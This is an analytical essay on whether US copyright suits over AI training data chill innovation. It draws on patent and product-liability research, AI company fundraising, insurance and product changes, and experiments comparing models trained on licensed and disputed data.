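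Mezzanotti's *Roadblock to Innovation* (2015, later revised several times) treated the *eBay* ruling as a natural experiment. The ruling applied to every company, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Mezzanotti instead scored each company by how much patent litigation there was in the fields of technology where it held patents. If the threat of injunctions had been holding back research, companies with high scores should have gained most from the ruling.

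Companies more exposed to patent litigation increased their patent applications slightly more than others did in the two years after the ruling. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, applications rose by 3% more, or almost one extra patent per company. Applications had followed similar paths at more and less exposed companies before the ruling, and Mezzanotti found no such increase when repeating the test with false, earlier dates for the ruling.

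Mezzanotti found that the rise in patenting reflected more than companies stockpiling patents to defend themselves. Later patents cited the new ones about as often as before, which suggests that average quality held up. The share of broad but rarely cited patents, which are useful mainly in court, fell by about 5%. Listed companies with more exposure also raised their research spending. Companies that had probably been short of finance before the ruling increased research relative to their assets, which suggests that the threat of injunctions had been using up money they needed.

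These results come from comparing more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so they don't show what happened overall. *Patent Policy and American Innovation After eBay* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2018), a study funded by Intel, looked for an effect on American innovation as a whole and found no evidence of one. Some experts had predicted that weaker patent rights would cause a collapse, but that did not happen either. Opponents of the ruling still argue that it lets large companies take inventions first and bargain afterwards. Hudson Institute's *The Loss of Injunctions under eBay* (2024) described the resulting attitude as "infringe now, pay later", and many authors would say the same of AI developers.

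None of these studies directly compares injunctions with damages, so they can't show which deters research more. The *eBay* ruling changed the rules on injunctions and left damages as they were. Investors valued the power to shut a product down. Mezzanotti tracked ten listed companies that earned most of their income from patent licences and settlements, and their shares fell by more than 3% on the day of the ruling. In Tucker's study, however, the fear of triple damages seems to have stopped new releases.

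AI developers already benefit from the *eBay* test, under which music publishers failed to get a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's training. Developers therefore have less to gain from further limits on injunctions than patent defendants had in 2006. But if courts began ordering companies to withdraw or destroy models, BlackBerry's experience suggests that settlements could rise far above the value of the disputed works.

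### When liability encourages research

Product liability, a manufacturer's responsibility for injuries caused by its products, can increase or reduce research. A company that has to pay for injuries has reason to invent a safer product, but it may give up the product if it expects to pay too much. The economists Viscusi and Moore measured both effects among American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993).

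Viscusi and Moore compared manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more innovation when expected liability was low to moderate, but with less when it was very high. For a manufacturer with average liability costs, the net effect was a 15% increase in research intensity, meaning research spending relative to the size of the business. Because the study did not follow a sudden change in the law, some other difference between risky and safe industries could account for part of the result.

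More recently, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) matched lawsuits with new products at leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the defendants and other companies selling that type became less likely to introduce new versions of it. We would expect this decline among the companies that hadn't been sued if they thought they might be sued next.

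Galasso and Luo found no decline in other device categories and no slowdown in patenting, and they found signs that litigation led companies to develop safer devices. Counting only new products in the affected categories would have shown a chilling effect but missed the signs of safer devices, while counting only patents would have shown no effect.

Copyright liability could likewise lead AI developers to build better filters or methods that need less data, but the incentive is weaker than it was for device makers. This is because statutory damages, unlike an injured patient's award, need not reflect any loss, and no filter can undo past downloading.

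Nobody knows where AI developers are on Viscusi and Moore's curve. A settlement the size of *Bartz* would cost a company like Meta about one week's capital spending at its 2025 rate, and could plausibly prompt more careful methods. The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of the same books, $72 billion, would have been many times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, and would surely be on the falling side of the curve.

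### When suppliers withdraw

Liability can also hurt an industry by driving away suppliers that earn very little from it. In the 1980s Vitek, a small Texas company, made jaw implants using Teflon from DuPont. Many implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers withdrew as well.

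Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used the sudden rise in suppliers' legal risk as a natural experiment. They found a large fall in innovation in medical implants, including by companies that had done nothing wrong. Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly. The suppliers had many other customers and could stop supplying the small implant market without cutting their own research, but implant makers could not easily do without the materials.

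Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials from most suits over finished implants. The law removed the suppliers' reason for withdrawing, but its passage doesn't show that it helped innovation recover, since implant makers had already had several years to look for other suppliers.

Two better-known cases also ended in federal laws:

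- **Vaccines.** Several manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines in the 1980s as lawsuits multiplied. In 1986 Congress moved most claims into a compensation fund, which it finances with a small tax on each dose.
- **Light aircraft.** Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production within a few years. American output never returned to the level of the late 1970s.

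These histories suggest that a narrow law can bring companies back, but they have no comparison group. Cessna's sales, for example, had also been hurt by a large stock of used planes. Of the three laws, the vaccine fund is closest to what some people propose for AI, because it replaced unpredictable damages with a small, known charge, much as a compulsory licence would. Vaccine makers wanted that change, but most rights holders and many developers oppose a compulsory licence.

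In AI, the nearest equivalents to DuPont are groups that compile training datasets and give them away or sell them cheaply. They earn little from each user and could face claims over millions of works, so one lawsuit might make them stop. Universities and start-ups would lose most, since frontier developers can collect web pages themselves. Cloud providers have far more reason to stay in the market than DuPont had, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn large sums from AI companies and own stakes in some of them.

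### Where the comparisons fail for a few large developers

Frontier developers are like the cash-rich companies that patent assertion entities prefer to sue, but much less like the companies that suffered most. Cohen and colleagues estimate that losing defendants cut their research by $164 million a year, which is about 0.2% of what Meta spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Mezzanotti's finding about scarce finance applies more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which still depend on outside investors, than to Google or Meta. Even at OpenAI and Anthropic, a suit would have to deter a large share of willing investors before research slowed much.

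Competition is an even bigger difference between AI developers and the companies in these studies. A hospital could wait a year for better imaging software, and a device maker that postponed a product could often sell it later, but an AI developer that waits a year may find its model worthless. AI developers are therefore less likely to pause voluntarily, but a court-imposed delay would do them more harm. Few patent or liability studies measure delay in a market that moves this fast, so their percentages don't translate directly into months of lost progress.

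The studies are also poor measures of total national innovation, which is what matters in a contest with China. Difference-in-differences measures how far affected companies fell behind unaffected ones. If GE stops improving its imaging software and a smaller American rival wins the customers, the country may lose little even though the study finds a large effect. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found no change in total innovation, which fits that pattern. Such replacement is less likely in frontier AI, because rights holders have sued nearly all the leading American developers over much the same conduct, and a ruling against training in general would affect every large American rival.

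Foreign companies faced the same patents as American ones. Acacia's first five defendants included a Japanese, a German and a Dutch company, and all of them needed a licence to keep selling the disputed software in the United States, wherever their engineers worked. Training is different because US copyright law generally covers only copying done in the United States. A developer that trains abroad may avoid a claim that an American rival has to defend against, so we cannot use even the best patent study to estimate how much of an advantage lawsuits over training data would give foreign companies.

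## How AI companies and their investors have behaved since the lawsuits began

Spending on American AI has risen every year since the copyright suits began. The table shows the running count of suits alongside the capital spending of two defendants, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), and investors' valuation of Anthropic.

| Year | US copyright suits against AI companies so far | Capital spending by Alphabet and Meta | Anthropic's valuation |
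|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 20 | $60 billion | About $4 billion (May) |
| 2024 | Fewer than 40 | $92 billion | About $18 billion (early in the year) |
| 2025 | 51 by October | $164 billion | $183 billion (September) |
| 2026 | 139 by the end of August | At least $290 billion planned | $1.5 trillion (November) |

OpenAI, the defendant in many of the best-known suits, was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. Google, which can pay for much from its own profits, announced plans to raise another $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026).

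### Anthropic's fundraising

Anthropic is the most useful company to follow because its legal risk changed sharply on known dates. In March 2025 investors valued it at $61.5 billion. When Judge Alsup certified the class in July, the maximum award for wilful infringement was $72 billion, more than the March valuation. Later that month, *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (Nolan, 2025) reported lawyers' warnings about severe statutory damages. Yet the same week, the press reported that investors were discussing a new round at a valuation of $170 billion.

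Anthropic disclosed on 26 August 2025 that it had settled the case. On 2 September it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and three days later the public learned that the settlement was for $1.5 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) described the deal as avoiding an existential risk to the business. The dates fit two explanations: investors may never have been worried about the case, or they may have wanted it settled before they invested.

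The $1.5 billion settlement came to less than 1% of the new valuation, as a lawyer pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, and it let Anthropic keep its models. It was still a large sum at the time, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. By the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in about $17 billion a quarter, according to a CNBC figure quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. At that rate, the settlement equals eight days' revenue. Anthropic is also paying in instalments, including $450 million on 19 August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

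Anthropic kept raising money after new suits were filed. On 28 January 2026, music publishers led by Concord and Universal sued the company over more than 20,000 songs. PPC Land's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for $3 billion over pirated songs* reported that damages could exceed $3 billion. About two weeks after the suit, Anthropic raised $30 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reported that it raised another $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. The *Bartz* settlement equals about 2.3% of the May round.

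More than a hundred authors who had left the *Bartz* class sued Anthropic in June over nearly 500 registered works (Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*). Even at $150,000 a work, their claim comes to about $75 million. Sony and Warner's music publishers filed a potentially much larger suit in August, seeking up to $150,000 for each of what they call tens of thousands of songs, plus $25,000 each time Anthropic removed copyright information (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*).

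Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October while these suits were pending. That Friday, the judge in the music publishers' case called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Investors still bought the shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)).

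Anthropic could now survive a $72 billion award, which would probably have bankrupted it in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so the award would have taken a little over half. But Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and a lender would count those commitments when judging how much cash the company could safely lose in court.

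In their complaint, Sony Music Publishing (2026) and the other plaintiffs argued that Anthropic treats its earlier $1.5 billion payment as "the cost of doing business" and that the sum is too small to deter it. They want a larger award, so they have a reason to play down that payment. But they are right that it did not visibly slow the company.

### Why rising investment does not rule out a chilling effect

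Nobody knows how much investors would have put into AI without the suits. Suppose fear of copyright liability reduced Anthropic's May round by 5%. Without that fear, the company would have raised about $68.4 billion. The missing $3.4 billion would be more than twice the *Bartz* settlement, but no outsider would have noticed it. Worried investors can also ask for a lower share price instead of staying away, and that discount would be just as hard to detect when Anthropic's valuation rose fivefold in eight months.

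Investors may also be counting on developers to win on fair use, or on Washington to step in if they lose. If so, current investment depends on those expectations, and an appeals court ruling against training could still cut it sharply. The suits could also have made the leading developers more valuable by keeping new competitors out, which would harm American AI while raising the valuations people cite as reassurance.

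Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic provides little evidence about whether the lawsuits have a chilling effect. Before Anthropic went public, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence said that it faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" than OpenAI and that this could affect when each company listed (City AM). Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI's March valuation and listed first. OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is consistent with a chilling effect on OpenAI, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year.

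A better method would be an event study, which measures how prices move when news breaks, as Lerner and Rafert did for the *Cablevision* ruling. No event study of the AI copyright rulings is good enough to rely on, and one would be difficult to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Alsup and Chhabria ruled in June 2025, and the rulings came only two days apart. Meta was listed, but it was worth about $1.8 trillion and made nearly all its money from advertising. Its market value often moves by 2%, or $36 billion, in a day, so the effect of a ruling that saved it $5 billion would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

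Anthropic's listing will help us measure investors' reactions to court rulings only when those reactions are very large. A 3% move in its shares is about $45 billion, or fifteen times what Concord and Universal are seeking. A 20% fall on the day a court ruled against training would be good evidence that investors had been relying on fair use, but we would learn almost nothing from a 1% fall.

Some professional investors' tools seem to give the suits little weight. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic on capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing, governance and the durability of its competitive advantage. Legal exposure is not one of the five categories, although a serious legal risk could presumably lower some of the scores.

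### What companies tell their shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public statement by a frontier developer about its own legal risks. About 30% of it, or 69,800 words, concerns risk (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Anthropic told investors that how some copyright doctrines apply to training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere. It also claimed a good-faith belief in fair use (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

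That wording could also help Anthropic defend itself against a finding of wilfulness. The company knows that plaintiffs read what it publishes, since it warned that its statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), so the length of Anthropic's warnings does not show how worried it is. Companies list so many risks largely for legal protection, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus left out but have little reason to object to a trivial one it included.

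The annual reports of Alphabet and Meta are even less informative. Both companies list intellectual property infringement among many AI risks, including defamation, bias and poor cybersecurity, and neither estimates its cost. American accounting rules partly explain the missing estimates. A company has to record a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. While the fair use question is unsettled, a defendant can argue that neither condition is met. Investors therefore have to estimate the potential cost as the plaintiffs do, from the number of works and the statutory range of damages per work.

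### What insurers exclude

Some insurers have become warier of covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI by a customer. AIG said it had no plans to apply its own exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for injuries and losses arising from generative AI.

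These exclusions may make little difference to claims over training data. An ordinary American business liability policy covers copyright infringement only in the company's own advertising, so it would probably never have paid for a developer's use of pirated books. Developers need specialist cover, which is scarce. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the ordinary statutory minimum of $362 million for the books in *Bartz*. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

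Insurers' withdrawal is some evidence that the risk is hard to price, but they were responding to bad advice from chatbots and costly software mistakes as well as to copyright. The loss of coverage should hurt small companies most, because a start-up with $10 million can't insure itself the way a developer with $131 billion can.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised, with various conditions, to defend business customers if rights holders sued them for using the companies' models. The companies were confident enough to take on the risk, but they probably made the promise because customers were nervous about being sued.

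### Where companies have changed course

The clearest signs of caution are the actions of individual companies. The table sorts the main examples by the kinds of chilling effect described earlier. None of them shows a fall in total investment.

| Case | What changed | What suffered | Size of developer | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS, 2021 | It closed | Who invests | Small | Thomson Reuters's suit, by the founders' account |
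| Suno and Udio, 2025 | They restricted downloads | Data and products | Small | Settlements with record companies |
| Books3, 2023 | Its main host removed it | Data and products, openness | Volunteers | A copyright complaint |
| Anthropic, 2024 | It began buying and scanning books | Data and products | Large | Legal worries about piracy |
| Google's MusicLM, 2023 | Google held it back for over three months | Data and products | Large | Fear of copying, among other concerns |
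| Meta in Europe, 2024–25 | It paused training on users' posts | Data and products | Large | Privacy law |
| Meta's Llama 2, 2023 | Meta stopped naming its data sources | Openness | Large | Uncertain |

### Start-ups under suit

ROSS, which closed in January 2021, is the best example of a lawsuit shutting down an AI company before judgment. But its closure may not be a chilling effect, because its copying turned out not to be fair use. Investors may have correctly judged that its defence was weak. The closure still ended any chance of ROSS lawfully training its search engine on its own material, which it might have done if anyone had been willing to fund the work.

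The music generator Suno fared very differently from ROSS. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. In November 2025, before settling with any of them, Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion. It reported about $200 million in annual revenue, and ROSS had no comparable revenue to show investors.

Antonio Rodriguez of the venture capital firm Matrix, an early backer of Suno, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that he probably would not have invested if the company had started out with deals with record labels, because it needed to build the product without constraints. He also thought the labels might sue investors, as they had after Napster. One investor's example does not show how many others declined, but it qualifies the surveys in which angel investors said that uncertain damages made them uncomfortable.

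Udio and Suno both changed their products when they settled. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and blocked song downloads the same day. After users protested, it gave them 48 hours to download their songs. It then planned a service in which songs would stay on its platform. Suno settled with Warner a few days after its funding round. It agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones, stop free users from downloading songs and cap downloads for paying customers.

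No court had decided whether either company's training was fair use, so the settlements may have ended a lawful practice. Their terms also went beyond payment. Udio's users can't take songs off its platform, so they can't put them on Spotify to compete with Universal's artists. Judges disagree about this kind of harm, known as market dilution, but Universal limited it by contract without having to prove it.

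### Changes to data

For legal reasons, Anthropic changed how it obtained books, but it did not give up the data. Alsup found that its staff had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it spent many millions of dollars on printed books to scan, often second-hand. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not sue until that August, although other writers had been suing Anthropic's competitors for more than a year.

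Copyright law did more or less what it was meant to do here, since Anthropic started paying for copies it could have taken. The change took money and staff time but is hard to call a lost opportunity, because Anthropic ended up with the books and a fair use ruling. It is less clear whether scanning is legally safe for other material. Sony and Warner's publishers are suing Anthropic and attack it for "destructively scanning" physical copies of music (Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*), and the judge in that case does not have to follow Alsup's ruling.

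In August 2023, the main host of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The programmer Shawn Presser had compiled it in 2020 so that people outside the large companies could train models on the kind of data OpenAI was thought to have. Academics and small companies lost the easiest way to get the files, while large developers that had already downloaded them kept their copies. Because the books were pirated, the removal was closer to copyright enforcement than to a chilling effect.

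Copyright does not explain every missing dataset. In December 2023, while artists were suing companies that had trained on its collection of links to more than five billion images, the German non-profit LAION withdrew the collection because Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in it. LAION published a cleaned version eight months later.

After the *Bartz* settlement, lawyers advised developers to keep detailed records of where their data came from and to destroy infringing datasets promptly (Ropes & Gray, *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement*, 2025). It is unknown how many developers have followed this advice, and they have reasons to hesitate. Good records let a developer prove that it bought a book, but also make it easier for a judge to certify a class. Destroying data can also look suspicious, as OpenAI has learned from the fight over its messages about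 deleted books.

### Products held back

In January 2023, Google announced MusicLM, which turned written descriptions into music, and said it had no plans to release it. Its researchers had found that about 1% of the music it generated closely matched something in the training data. They listed misappropriation of creative work and cultural bias as risks. That May, Google let the public try a version that would not imitate particular artists or produce vocals. So the delay was short, and Google has since sold much better music generators.

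Music seems to have made developers cautious earlier than other media did. In 2022 Stability AI released an image generator that it had trained on pictures from across the web. Dance Diffusion, a music project it backed, used only copyright-free or donated recordings, and its developers explained that releasing a model trained on copyrighted music could cause legal trouble. Because the projects shared a backer and record companies, unlike illustrators, were famous for suing, this is about the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison. However, music models were also thought more likely to repeat their training data, so who might sue was not the only difference.

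Meta's pause in Europe lasted much longer than Google's delay with MusicLM. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to wait before training on public posts by European adults, after campaigners had complained in eleven countries. Meta put its plans on hold at once and didn't begin the training until late May 2025. It also postponed its AI assistant in Europe, saying that without local data the product would be second-rate.

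No copyright suit is known to have made a frontier developer stop training for nearly that long. European privacy regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, more than $5 billion for Meta, and can order it to stop without waiting years for a trial. Meta also gave up relatively little by complying, because it could still train on everyone else's posts. The case suggests that even very rich developers will pause when an authority can act quickly and the disputed data is easy to separate. American copyright suits have rarely met either condition.

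### Less openness about training data

Of the changes since the lawsuits began, researchers complain most about secrecy. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed each source of training data and how much of the total it supplied. The list included Books3, and the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* used that disclosure against the company in July. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

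Meta must have written most of the second paper before the authors sued, so the timing is less damning than it looks. OpenAI had already withheld more in March 2023, when it disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. No author had sued the company by then, although programmers had sued it over computer code the previous November.

Court records give more direct evidence. Documents unsealed in *Kadrey* show Meta employees planning not to disclose that they had trained on Library Genesis. One employee also warned that licensing even a single book would weaken the company's fair use argument, as Gibson's theory of cautious licences would predict of a defendant. Anthropic's planners also wanted to keep their scanning project quiet. Fear of lawsuits may not have been their only reason, since a competitor could have copied the idea.

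EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes models and datasets, thought the suits' main effect was to make companies more secretive about their data. When it released a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text in June 2025, its director, Stella Biderman, wrote that the suits had not much changed how companies obtained data but had "drastically decreased" their transparency. Researchers at some companies had told the group that they could not publish their work on data because of lawsuits. These accounts are second-hand and come from an organisation that wants more openness, but the researchers were describing decisions they had seen first-hand.

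Stanford's index of transparency among AI developers is consistent with this. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in late 2025, though partly because the index changed its questions and the companies it covered. The index also measures many subjects besides data.

Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and a similar California law followed in January 2026. xAI sued to block the California law days before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. Competition alone would give a developer good reason to keep a list of its best data private, but a developer may well also prefer to cite trade secrets rather than admit that it fears copyright owners.

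## How much AI capability depends on the disputed data

Developers now disclose so little about their training data that outsiders cannot tell how much the best models depend on the disputed works. Researchers have trained smaller models with and without contested material and compared their scores. Leaving out websites whose owners object to AI training made almost no difference to general ability. Training only on openly licensed text reduced performance more, and including books improved scores on some tests but not others. No developer is known to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

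### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then have it practise tasks, rewarding good answers. The table lists the main training materials.

| Material | What it mainly teaches | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
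| Web pages | General knowledge and everyday language | Contested, above all by news publishers |
| Books | Long, coherent argument and narrative | Contested, with the greatest risk for pirated copies |
| Computer code | Programming, and probably reasoning | Partly contested, though much code has an open licence |
| Licensed archives and feeds | Recent news and specialist subjects | Uncontested for the uses the contract covers |
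| Text written by other models | Explanations and worked solutions | Unsettled if those models learned from unlicensed works |
| Practice tasks with checkable answers | Mathematics, programming and following instructions | Rarely contested |

Most web text used to train AI models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says it holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion each month. Anyone can read these pages, but most are under copyright. Their legal status is unclear in Europe too. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch training dataset, found it uncertain whether training on Common Crawl complies with EU law, so the dataset's compilers took only pages with permissive licences.

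Frontier developers don't publish the proportions of their training data, but the Swiss universities behind the open Apertus models do. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that general web text fell from about two thirds of the text in the early stages of the model's latest pretraining to about one third in the last main stage, while the share of code and mathematics rose from 15% to 41%. Some of the mathematics also came from web pages, so the model still relied on the web after this shift.

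### Models trained only on openly licensed text

The strictest experiment is in *The Common Pile v0.1*, by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025). They collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or that its owners allow anyone to use, change and share, including research papers, code, government documents, Wikipedia and old books. They left out text written by language models because it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

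The researchers first trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters (weights), each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile averaged 40.8 across seven benchmarks (standard tests), while the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered selection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7.

Most of that gap came from two common-sense tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, the Common Pile model scored 39.9 and its rival 48.2. On PIQA, which asks practical questions about physical objects, they scored 65.8 and 73.4. The Common Pile model did as well as its rival on school science and academic subjects. Kandpal and colleagues noted that the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport, which earlier research had linked to HellaSwag scores. The gap may therefore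 have less to do with a lack of the books and newspapers in the lawsuits than with a lack of casual writing, whose authors are unlikely to sue.

The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the two programming tests.

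| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, first version | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma beat both of Meta's models overall, but only because it was much better at programming. Without the programming tests, it trailed LLaMA by one point and Llama 2 by 1.5. Those gaps are small, and programming is an important skill for a country worried about its lead in AI. But the other models with similar training budgets dated from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since become better at filtering web text.

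Quantity is a bigger problem than quality. After filtering, the Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens, judging by the file sizes Kandpal and colleagues report. They reached two trillion by repeating the text, some of it up to 16 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile has appeared since 2020, but a frontier developer limited to it today would soon run out.

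A smaller follow-up, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), had similar results. It introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. TinyComma did better than other openly licensed models of about its size but worse than the models trained on riskier data.

### Leaving out the websites that object

A less drastic approach is to use the ordinary web but respect website owners' objections. Owners state these in a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs may collect. Since mid-2023, many publishers have used it to refuse AI companies.

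Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with a large set of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked any of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when its pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 on ten general tests, and the one trained with them included averaged 42.5.

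The difference is too small to mean anything. It slightly reverses if we drop one test on which the scores varied widely. Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which supplied roughly another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6.

One reason is that other websites repeat what newspapers report. The filtering reduced the share of documents that had a 50-token passage in common with a New York Times article from 0.35% to 0.27%. The model lost a little knowledge of what the newspaper had covered but could learn most general facts from other sources.

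Medicine was an exception. Adding the blocked medical sites to the last part of training, after a model had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens, raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 and its score on a mixed test of public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. A few specialist publishers may therefore matter more than the whole news industry, at least for some uses.

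This experiment measures the value of text whose owners have opted out. Most of the remaining 92% is also under copyright, so the experiment does not measure the value of all unlicensed text. It also does not measure the value of pirated books, since both models were trained only on web data.

The first generation of Apertus models applies the same rule at a much larger scale, with up to 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers applied websites' current objections to old pages too, which removed more English text than text in other languages. They also avoided paywalled sources and used a training method designed to reduce word-for-word memorisation.

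Before post-training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 averages 43.5 on tests of factual knowledge, against 42.1 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. But Meta released Llama 3.1 more than two years earlier, and Apertus is far behind Qwen3.5 9B, at 60.1. The larger Apertus also trails the best models of its class on most measures. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the data rules, because the developers also had different budgets and methods. OLMo 3, another fully open model, scores 74.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems when allowed to reason at length, while the similarly sized Apertus scores 22.9. Both models' training data is published, so something other than access to secret or pirated data must explain a gap that large.

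### Norway's books and newspapers

None of these experiments added professionally published books under copyright. The National Library of Norway could do so legally, because it holds digital copies of nearly every Norwegian book and most of the country's newspapers. After rights holders asked to be paid for AI training, the culture ministry asked the library to find out what their works contributed.

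de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained models with seven billion parameters on about 256 billion tokens each. One dataset had no protected books and almost no protected newspapers, and the other included them. The fuller dataset raised the average score by 6.7%. The researchers also gave the first model some extra training on particular kinds of work:

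| Material added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

Some of these gains may come from the extra training. The fuller dataset was also twice as large, so its model was trained on more varied text with less repetition. Even so, newspapers mattered far more here than in the American web data, probably because there is much less Norwegian text to replace them.

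The advantage almost vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing French model trained mainly on English text. De la Rosa and colleagues suggested that either Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or its training data already included similar works. If the second explanation is right, the apparently clean model would have got its ability from disputed data. Mistral has not disclosed enough to settle the question.

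### What pirated books did for Meta's models

*Kadrey v. Meta* produced the best evidence of how much a large developer values books. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a summary of the case, records that Meta first tried to license books but gave up because this was harder than it had expected. In unsealed messages, a senior manager urged colleagues to get books as soon as possible because they were "actually more important than web data".

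Meta also ran ablation experiments, which add or remove one component and measure the effect. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's score by 4.5% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. On a test of social common sense, books improved the score by up to 5.5%. In the Norwegian experiments, fiction lowered the average score, so either its value depends heavily on the test or one of these results is misleading. The Norwegian model trained on fiction wrote more varied prose, an improvement that ordinary benchmarks would barely detect.

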